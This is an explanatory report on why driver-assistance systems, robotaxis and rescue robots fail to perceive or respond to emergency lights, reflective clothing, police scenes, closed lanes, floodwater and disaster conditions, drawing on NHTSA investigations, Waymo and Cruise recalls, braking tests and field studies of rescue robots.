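The researchers made their own dataset by selecting about 27,500 night images from BDD100K and adding a red or blue glare at a random spot in each. They retrained copies of three detectors on these images and trained a separate network to remove the glare from an image before a detector receives it. The combined system, Caracetamol, runs the original detector alongside the retrained one and merges their results, so it keeps everything the original finds.

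The team tested the parts on real frames from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The table gives the share of car detections with a confidence above 0.5.

| Detector | Original | Glare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 46% | 89% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| SSD | 47% | 39% | 27% | 56% |

For YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, most of the gain came from retraining. This suggests that the images still contained the information the detectors needed, but that the detectors had not been trained enough on images like these. SSD, however, got worse with retraining alone, which is hard to explain by a shortage of training examples alone. Glare removal by itself did not help. Four existing methods for removing lens flare were no better, although they make pictures look cleaner to people.

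The retrained copies had also been trained on tens of thousands of ordinary driving images, whereas the originals had been trained on COCO. The paper doesn't include a copy retrained on unaltered driving images, which would have shown how much the painted lights contributed. A second training set, made from the same photographs but with lights added by a neural network, is a partial substitute. It raised YOLOv3 only to 52%, so driving images alone are unlikely to explain that model's jump to 89%. Faster R-CNN reached 85% with the second set, so driving images may account for more of its gain.

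More seriously, the evaluation measured only confidence, so a detector that gave higher scores to everything, including reflections, would have done just as well. YOLOv3's scores became steadier with both parts in place. They all lay between 0.59 and 0.82, and the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. But the results don't include a count of false alarms, and merging two detectors' output can only add to them. Speed is less of an obstacle, since glare removal increased YOLOv3's processing time from 21 to 26 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card.

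### Teslas and stopped emergency vehicles

The research began with a series of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), which opened a federal investigation that August, lists 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Autopilot or its adaptive cruise control was on as the cars approached. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, and the scenes had warning measures such as flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board.

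Later that month, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its cars detected flashing lights, flares, cones and reflective vests, and how low light affected detection. In late September Tesla sent some cars an "Emergency Light Detection Update", intended to recognise flashing lights in the dark, warn the driver and adjust the car's speed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) reports that NHTSA then asked why Tesla had not treated the update as a recall. The update at least suggests that Tesla saw room for improvement in how its cars responded to emergency lights in the dark.

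By June 2022, NHTSA had listed 16 crashes, all on controlled-access highways and some involving road-maintenance trucks. For the crashes with video, its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) estimates that a driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, or about 230 metres at 65 mph. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although every car recorded hands on the wheel.

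Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic braking came on in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. So in most cases some part of the car's software detected an obstacle, but too late to prevent the crash.

NHTSA eventually looked well beyond emergency scenes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, including 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, 13 of them fatal. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could time the approach, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds. Drivers didn't brake, or braked only in the last second, in 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what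 it could do.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. The remedy, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, was to give drivers more alerts and eventually suspend those who repeatedly failed to pay attention from using Autosteer, the steering function. These measures address how well drivers supervise the car rather than how well it detects emergency scenes. In April 2024, after 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether the remedy works.

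### Did the lights cause the crashes?

The experiments make it plausible that flashing lights contributed to the crashes. Most of the crashes listed in 2021 happened in the dark, where the laboratory effect is strongest, and one would expect late detection if confidence kept dipping below a threshold. But the detectors in the experiments were not Tesla's, and many of the cars that crashed had radar as well as cameras. On their page about an earlier version of the work, then called EpileptiCar, Feldman, Shams and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect was behind the crashes.

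Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, says the same in *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. The article also quotes NHTSA saying that some driver-assistance systems "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This confirms a problem at scenes with lights, but doesn't show that the lights cause it.

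Driver inattention is a weaker objection than it may seem, because these crashes require both a system that fails to stop and a driver who fails to notice. In the earliest crash on NHTSA's list, a car hit a fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Federal crash investigators found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to the lawyer Ashleigh Krick. That finding doesn't explain why the system failed to stop the car.

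A better objection is that stopped vehicles are difficult for some systems even without flashing lights. On radar, a parked fire engine approaches at the same speed as a bridge, a sign or the road surface. Some systems ignore stationary radar echoes when the car is moving fast, to avoid braking for harmless objects. A system that brakes on weaker evidence may brake unnecessarily. NHTSA separately investigated complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly with nothing in the way, though it closed that inquiry after finding little demonstrated hazard.

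The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, tests automatic braking with stationary targets that have no emergency lights. Carrier Management (2024) reported that when IIHS introduced a harder version with speeds of up to 43 mph, only one of the first ten small SUVs earned a good rating. Cars have since improved, and more than 77% of the 2026 models IIHS had tested earned an acceptable or good rating, but the tests' top speed is still well below highway speed. NHTSA (2026) also found that, in poor visibility, Teslas have lost track of vehicles ahead or never detected them.

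NHTSA dropped a crash in Laguna Beach, California, from its list because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. A list that leaves out such cases can't show whether lights make a crash more likely. The wider review is more informative. Its detailed part, which runs to August 2022, contains 143 frontal collisions. Even if these include all 16 crashes from the earlier list, those are only 11% of the total, so most of the collisions happened in other settings. The review doesn't count the emergency scenes that Teslas passed safely, so it gives no crash rate for such scenes.

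A direct test would drive the same car towards the same parked vehicle many times at night, with the parked vehicle's flashing lights on in half the runs and off in the rest.

### Reflective clothing

IIHS ran an experiment of that kind with clothing. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Portable lights imitated street lighting at 10 lux or at 20 lux, the level recommended for US crossings. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs, but the rate varied widely by model, from 2% for the Subaru Forester to 84% for the Honda CR-V and 88% for the Mazda CX-5.

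The table shows the average percentage by which each car reduced its speed before impact, with its headlights dipped. A figure of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Clothing and street lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux | Slowed somewhat | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, none | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
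| Reflective strips, any level | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

Because the mannequin, speed and lighting were held constant, any change in braking must have come from how the system perceived the clothing. Reflective strips stopped the Mazda from braking at all, and did the same to the Honda under street lighting. The jacket improved the Mazda's braking on an unlit road but worsened it under bright lighting. The Forester's results show that reflective material does not inherently cause this problem, and an emergency worker's protection in this test depended mainly on which car was approaching.

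Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the reflective strips as separate pieces and not as a human figure. Strips on moving joints help drivers recognise a pedestrian at night because they show the motion of a walking body, so the strips make the systems worse at detecting pedestrians while making drivers better at it. But the strips were on black clothing, while emergency workers usually wear them on bright fluorescent material, which might keep the outline of the body intact.

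Later tests used real safety clothing. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, all from 2024 or 2025. The mannequin wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands, which together met the highest US visibility standard. By day, the safety clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night, its effect ranged from helping some cars avoid more collisions to stopping others from detecting the mannequin at all. With the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, whereas their predecessors avoided none in AAA's 2019 night tests.

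In the latest test, in October 2026, Germany's largest motoring club, ADAC, tested six current cars in the dark, including models from BYD and Tesla (ntv, *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*, 2026). *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six recognised an adult in an ordinary safety vest in time. That is encouraging for emergency workers, though a vest is only part of what they usually wear.

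Children in reflective clothing fared worse than the adult. Cars often recognised them too late or not at all, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026). Auto Świat's *Założył odblaski i "zniknął" dla aut. Nawet nie próbowały hamować* describes a scenario in which a child in a reflective jacket ran out from behind a parked car and most of the cars failed to brake in time. The difference between the child and adult results can't be attributed to clothing alone, because a child who appears suddenly is a smaller target and leaves less time to react.

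Carmakers have had little incentive to prepare for reflective clothing. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the mannequins in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that such fixed requirements may encourage carmakers to tune their software too narrowly to the mannequin, and recommend that testing organisations vary its clothes.

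## How have driverless cars behaved at emergency scenes and on flooded roads?

An attentive driver can still stop the car when a driver-assistance system fails to brake for a fire engine, but a driverless car has no such backup. In its July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the cars' inability to detect emergency scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a shortcoming in a system whose parts are all working.

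Morrison also refused to treat emergency scenes as "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too unusual to plan for. US fire departments answer more than 35 million calls a year, according to the National Fire Protection Association, or about 100,000 a day. Most are medical calls, but a fleet of several thousand taxis will still meet emergency crews routinely.

The letter doesn't name any company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says its details point to Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the country. The article cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo, including one while an officer was responding to a mass shooting. In June, an officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment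 building.

NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings before the end of July and specified no penalties. It didn't ask them to publish anything, so the best public evidence of what Waymo changed is in its recall filings. NHTSA has also begun work on performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A week after the letter, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how the cars behave on the road. By the end of November, Waymo had recalled its whole fleet twice more and stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

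### Cruise in San Francisco

San Francisco's fire department made similar complaints in 2023, when Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were expanding there. By August, the department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way. That January, firefighters at a fire had to smash the front window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. The public record doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the hoses or detected something low and flat and classified it as safe to cross.

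A collision that August is easier to analyse because Cruise published its own account. A fire engine on its way to a call moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light and hit a Cruise car entering the junction on green, injuring the car's passenger. Cruise said its car had identified the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from background noise, and the engine almost as soon as it came into view from behind the buildings on the corner. But it said the software had trouble predicting the path of a vehicle on the wrong side of the road, and the car braked too late. If this account is right, the failure was in prediction rather than detection. However, Cruise had a lot to lose. The day after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked it to halve its fleet.

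Cruise's clearest perception failure came on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it pulled over to the kerb. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as a person. It also wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

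The camera had recorded the information the software needed, but the software failed to recognise the woman, probably because a person lying partly under a car looks very different from the pedestrians in ordinary training images. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the police

The Waymos that responders had to move present a different problem. A car that stays stopped in the way may have detected everything around it but have no plan for getting out, as happened to many Waymos when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025.

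On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol closed lanes of Interstate 280 to clear debris, using a "traffic break" in which patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them. A Waymo reached the front of the queue and tried to pass. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes video of the car edging towards a gap, pausing, and then abandoning the attempt when a patrol car swerved into its path. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it had also driven briefly onto the shoulder.

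The Waymo almost certainly detected the patrol cars, since it aimed for the space beside them, but it seems to have misread them as slow traffic to overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a traffic break the first time, too, but staying behind the police because officers who swerve across the road with their lights on clearly don't want anyone to pass. More training images of patrol cars would not necessarily teach software to infer this.

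Two weeks later, a Waymo drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, according to Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). This report comes from one small local outlet, so it deserves some caution. A failure to detect is more plausible here, because police tape is about 7.5 centimetres wide and spans only about a tenth of a degree from 40 metres away, or less if it twists in the wind. But the car may equally have detected the tape and treated it as harmless litter.

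One of Waymo's two November recalls concerns junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that Waymo had fixed the software before it filed the recall. Since the cars did stop at first, they had probably detected the officer or at least some reason to wait. An earlier recall, over school buses, has the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after the recall repair, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos over school-bus violations.

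In most of these cases, the car seems to have detected the important objects but misjudged what they meant or what to do. The cases therefore support the claim that *perception* fails in emergencies less than their number suggests. The evidence may be skewed, however, because bystanders can film a car hesitating in front of a police officer, but only the company can tell when a detector missed something that the car happened to avoid anyway.

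### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall reports are more precise than news stories because the company has to describe the defect and, often, the events that revealed it. Three of its 2026 recalls concern roads that were closed or impassable.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Defect | Incidents | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | On faster roads, may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | San Antonio, 20 April | Limits on where and when the cars drove |
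| June | 3,871 | May enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed | 13 in April and May | Limits on freeway driving |
| November | 4,488 | May enter closed freeway lanes | 11 from 1 October to 9 November | Software update, then no freeway driving |

The June recall began with six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. The cars either failed to detect the signs or failed to interpret them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

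On 18 May, seven more Waymos entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that closed them. A car that passes between cones without hitting them has probably detected them as obstacles but not recognised that together they form a barrier. Waymo attributed the incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo had the cars' complete recordings but did not say how many of the seven incidents involved each error.

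Waymo's remedy improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to recall documents described by Rivers and Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The company says that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

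The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV cited the traffic break and three Waymos that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, after earlier fixes had failed to prevent a recurrence. (Some accounts date the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so these may not be the same three cars as on 9 November.) Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a final remedy.

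These incidents also came in clusters, with all 13 in the June recall happening on three dates. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one car fails to recognize a closure, the next is likely to fail too. A human driver who misreads a sign doesn't cause the drivers behind to misread it, though they might follow the first car through.

### Why water is hard to see

Still water is difficult for a camera to detect because it reflects its surroundings, especially when viewed from far away. Seen from straight above, water reflects only about 2% of the light that falls on it. A camera 2 metres above the road views water 10 metres ahead at an angle of about 11 degrees to the surface, where it reflects about 30%. At 30 metres, the angle is less than 4 degrees and the water reflects about two thirds. A distant flood therefore appears largely as a reflection of the sky, a wall or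 street lamps. It has no fixed colour or texture for a detector to be trained on, and a shiny wet road can look much the same.

Higher speeds make floodwater harder to recognise in time. A car at 45 mph on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop, assuming it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and more if the software takes time to decide. It must therefore recognise the flood from at least that far away, where the camera views the water at a very shallow angle. On a slow street, the car can get much closer before it has to decide.

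Lidar and radar have related problems. A lidar pulse that hits smooth water at a shallow angle mostly reflects away from the car, leaving a gap in the scan. Very dark or wet asphalt can also leave gaps. Sometimes the pulse bounces off the water, hits a wall beyond it and returns by the same route, so the wall appears in the scan as a surface below the road. When rain or wind ruffles the water, more of the pulse can return, making the surface easier to detect. Radar waves also reflect away from smooth water.

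Measuring depth is even harder, because the sensors need a signal from the road underneath. Mud blocks the camera's view of the road. Water absorbs lidar light of 1.5 micrometres within a few millimetres, and absorbs radar waves just as quickly. A car may therefore detect floodwater without being able to tell how deep it is.

Software can sometimes work out the depth indirectly. Standing water is level, so a car with an accurate map of the road's height could find the water's edge and calculate how far the road drops beyond it. If the road falls by 2 centimetres per metre, the water 15 metres past the edge is 30 centimetres deep, enough to float many cars, according to the US National Weather Service. The calculation fails if the flood has washed away part of the road, or if the car can't locate the edge accurately. A current can also push a car sideways at a depth it could otherwise cross.

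### The flood recall

Waymo's flood recall involved a planning error as well as the difficulty of seeing water. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car may slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a lane that might be too flooded to cross. So the planning software could let a car continue even after its perception system had detected a possible hazard. An engineer could reduce the danger without improving the sensors, by making the car stop whenever it can't rule out deep water. But more cars would then stop in front of harmless puddles, and some would block traffic or an ambulance.

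The recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April, when a driverless Waymo entered a flooded lane during extreme weather. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Waymo's interim update limited driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood.

Such a restriction works only if the company knows about the danger in advance. On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during heavy rain and stayed there for about an hour until staff recovered it. Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory, which are among the signals it uses to prepare the fleet. The company then suspended service in Atlanta and paused it in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms. Forecasts can keep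 most cars away from most floods, but the cars still have to rely on their sensors in sudden ones.

People also handle floods badly. More than half of US flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water, according to figures the National Weather Service uses in its public safety campaigns. Human drivers have the same trouble judging depth, and wanting to get home may make them more likely than a robotaxi to take the risk.

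### Compared with human drivers

Waymo's general safety record is strong. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with crash records for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. These are large reductions in common and dangerous kinds of crash, so mistakes at emergency scenes are unlikely to outweigh the overall benefit.

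But, like the company's overall figures, they don't separate emergencies from other driving. They also provide little evidence about the worst weather, because Waymo takes its cars off the road when it expects severe storms, while human drivers' records include people who drove in such storms.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that cars with automated driving were generally less likely than human drivers to crash in similar situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. This is not strong evidence that poor light degrades perception, because the study compared crashes with crashes and did not measure how far each group drove at those hours. A difference in driving habits could produce the same result. Suppose robotaxis have half the human crash rate in all light, but do 20% of their driving at dawn and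 dusk while people do 5%. A larger share of robotaxi crashes would then happen at those hours, and the comparison would make dawn and dusk look 4.75 times as dangerous for robotaxis as for people, even though robotaxis are safer at every hour.

Human drivers also hit emergency crews. The Emergency Responder Safety Institute has typically counted between 40 and 65 responders struck and killed on US roads each year since 2019. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 50 deaths amount to one in every 64 billion miles. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. At the human rate, about 0.001 deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo's cars could be a hundred times as dangerous to responders as human drivers are and would still, most likely, have killed none, so a record without such deaths is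 almost no evidence either way.

### Missing denominators

The lists of incidents leave out the scenes that cars handled without trouble, so they can't give a failure rate either. The 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November would be a failure rate of 1% if Waymo's cars met 1,100 closed freeway lanes in that time, and 0.01% if they met 110,000. The published accounts don't show which is closer. Comparing the 13 incidents in the spring with the 11 in the autumn also doesn't show whether the June remedy helped, because the fleet had grown and the number of freeway miles had probably changed.

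A driverless taxi may drive thousands of miles between two fires, so dividing its mistakes at fires by its total miles will make almost any system look good. Dividing them by the number of fires it came upon would be fairer.

Small counts are even less informative when incidents cluster. If five cars drive past the same closure sign on the same day, the five incidents are not independent tests of the software. The 13 incidents in the June recall may involve only a few different road layouts.

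The count of failures is incomplete too. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and the Assembly's figures show 927 such reports in 12 months, but delays to ambulances don't count as crashes. People learn of these delays if a fire crew files a complaint or someone posts a video, so robotaxis will appear worse in cities whose fire departments keep careful records.

The lists can show that a failure is possible and that it recurs after a repair, and Waymo's filings show both for closed lanes. Human drivers are probably better than Waymo's cars at obeying police officers and temporary closures, since few people would try to pass a line of patrol cars. But that judgement rests on a handful of cases, and human drivers also do badly in some of the same places, such as US roadworks, where crashes kill almost 900 people a year.

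### State rules for first responders

Texas and California have both introduced rules that deal directly with emergency scenes. After robotaxis blocked first responders in Texas, the state brought in licensing, required emergency response plans and strengthened its oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Texas researchers Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) had already catalogued situations ranging from routine police stops to crash investigations, and developed a guide to help crews recognise and deal with the cars.

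California's 2026 rules allow police to cite driverless cars for traffic violations. They also let emergency officials draw an electronic boundary around an incident and order a company's fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. A company whose cars break the rule may face permit restrictions or suspension, according to the Sierra Daily News.

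A boundary of this kind avoids the perception problem, because a car that never gets near smoke or police tape doesn't need to recognise them. But it works only if an official has time to send the order, and the officers on Interstate 280 had no contact with Waymo before or after they blocked its car. Two minutes is also long enough for a car to travel a mile at 30 mph, so the first cars to reach a new fire will still have to recognise it.

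## Why have robots failed at real disaster sites?

Unlike a driverless car, a typical rescue robot doesn't have to recognise anything. A remote operator steers it, watches its video and decides whether a grey shape is a beam or an arm. Reports from disaster sites are therefore good evidence of what dust, darkness and heat do to cameras and machinery, but only indirect evidence of how an AI detector would perform on the same pictures. The reports also trace most failures to causes other than perception, such as broken tracks, tangled cables, lost radio links and tired operators.

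### The failure records

Much of the evidence comes from Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has taken robots to disasters since 2001. Her book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 incidents up to 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). In an interview, *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy counts 13 "terminal" failures, which ended a mission. She attributes about 51% of failures to human error, and blames the robots' designers for much of it. The percentage probably has a different base, since no whole number out of 13 comes to 51%. Better perception might have prevented some of these human errors. For example, an operator might drive into a hole because the camera didn't show it.

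*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a thesis that Murphy supervised, covers 44 failures of ground robots from 13 studies of search and rescue and urban military work. It classifies each failure as physical or human. Most physical failures came from the control system or the effectors, which are the parts that move a robot or act on its surroundings, such as tracks and arms. Human failures were either mistakes, in which someone chose the wrong action, or slips, in which someone carried out the right action badly, and slips were more common. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure.

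*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 robot models. Only one covered a real crisis, the World Trade Center response. Another followed 13 robots through two years of regular use, and the other eight were field tests. Over those two years, the platform caused 42% of field robots' failures and the control system caused 29%. Everything else, including sensors, radios and batteries, caused at most 29%.

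These figures suggest that cameras rarely break, but they are not evidence that the pictures are good enough. If an operator overlooks a casualty on screen, no equipment has failed, so the miss is recorded only if someone discovers it later.

Human error is still common with newer machines. Murphy, Manzini and Peres documented 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. Errors occurred in all but three missions. They delayed data delivery in 27 missions and kept crews from completing four, but none directly caused a drone to fail physically.

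Murphy argues in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* that an emergency makes the operators' job harder and leaves them less able to do it. They have to recognise altered surroundings from unfamiliar angles, often when the emergency has left them short of sleep. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in 2018, where one stretch of work lasted more than 24 hours, a crew had to fly the same mapping mission three times because the drone hadn't recorded the images correctly. On another flight, a drone hovered without taking pictures because its altitude limit was still set for the US mainland.

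### The World Trade Center, 2001

Rescuers first used robots in an urban search after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first ten days, when teams took robots to the rubble eight times, used them on four of those trips and searched eight voids. Most of the robots they used were the size of a shoebox and trailed a cable for power and control. On average, a robot spent less than seven minutes in a void.

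Most voids were full of paper, and the robots often sank into it. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Operators preferred colour cameras because grey dust covers everything inside a collapsed building, so a patch of colour might be a survivor who was bleeding or had shaken off some dust. Thermal cameras can normally find a dusty body by its warmth, but the rubble here was so hot that a body would not have stood out.

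The robots' viewpoint made their video even harder to interpret. The cameras were close to the ground, had a narrow field of view and gave no sense of depth, so robots got caught on obstacles just out of view. Operators spent about 10% of the running time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the cameras' automatic brightness control cancelled out almost any change. They said they were trying anything to get a better view.

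The clearest perception failure involved video from inside a hollow steel beam. The video showed three sets of human remains, but rescuers at the site identified only one, even after many of them had watched it repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others when they reviewed the tapes later. All three sets were visible in the video, so the failure was in human recognition. Murphy suggests that fatigue contributed.

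A detector might have missed the same remains, but nobody ran one. A year earlier, researchers had demonstrated software that drew operators' attention to skin colour, heat and movement, but it ran on an older robot and they couldn't readily transfer it to the newer model. The wireless robots' video compression also removed details that vision software needs.

Other problems stopped the robots. One robot's rubber track came off, probably because heat had softened it, and a piece of metal jammed another robot's track. The only wireless robot in the rubble had 1 minute 40 seconds of interrupted video before its link failed completely, seven minutes into the run. The team then tried to pull the robot out by its safety rope, but the rope broke. Cables avoided radio loss, but operators had to tug them about once a minute to stop them tangling.

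CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) points out that the robots found no survivors because there were none to find. CRASAR, the rescue-robot centre that coordinated the work, judges the robots a success by the usual standards for search tools: better performance than existing tools, frequency of use and acceptance by professionals. The robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. Search dogs were ineffective because fire interfered with scent.

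### Fukushima Daiichi

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, its operator, TEPCO, sent robots into buildings that were too radioactive for people to enter unprepared. That April, remotely operated PackBots took readings in Units 1 and 3 that allowed workers to go in. In Unit 2, vapour fogged the window in front of a PackBot's camera, and the robot could not complete the same mission. In October, a robot called Quince surveyed Unit 2's upper floors, but its communication cable snagged and broke on the way back, leaving it stranded.

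Radiation can also damage the camera. In February 2017, TEPCO sent a robot into Unit 2's containment vessel to clear a path for a survey robot. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi NPS Prompt Report* (2017) states that the camera went dark after about two hours, when the robot had cleared only a fifth of the planned area.

The dose estimates make the robot's failure unsurprising. The Associated Press article *Robot probes show Japan reactor cleanup worse than expected* (2017) gives the robot's planned working time as 10 hours at 100 sieverts per hour, a total of 1,000 sieverts. A few sieverts received in a short time can kill a person. A timeline from the IAEA (2017), the UN's nuclear agency, includes an estimate of about 650 sieverts per hour for the clearing mission. At that rate, a robot would receive 1,000 sieverts in just over an hour and a half.

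Once a camera has gone dark, no amount of training data can recover the lost information. TEPCO officials said later probes might need more radiation-resistant cameras. Before a camera fails, however, the damage to its images can help estimate the radiation level. In January 2017, the dose estimate of about 530 sieverts per hour came from the amount of noise in the images.

The survey robot, Scorpion, went in a week after the clearing attempt. *Robot stuck in Fukushima No. 2 reactor on 1st try, abandoned* reports that it got stuck in deposits and TEPCO abandoned it. The mission ended because the robot couldn't move, regardless of what its camera could see.

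### Mines

At the Midas gold mine in Nevada in 2007, rescuers lowered a robot about 35 metres into a void to look for a missing miner. The robot scanned the area where they later recovered the miner's body, but its lamps were too weak for the operators to see it. The camera was working, so brighter lamps might have revealed the body.

Elsewhere, robots mostly had trouble with physical conditions in the mines. At Browns Fork in Kentucky in 2004, the robot was too tall for the passage. At Sago in West Virginia in 2006, a robot went about 700 metres before its operator accidentally drove it off the path, perhaps partly because of poor visibility, and it overturned. At Pike River in New Zealand in 2010, falling water disabled an army bomb-disposal robot 550 metres into the mine. CRASAR's *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010), written while 29 miners were still missing, called search and rescue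 one of the hardest settings for robots, if not the hardest.

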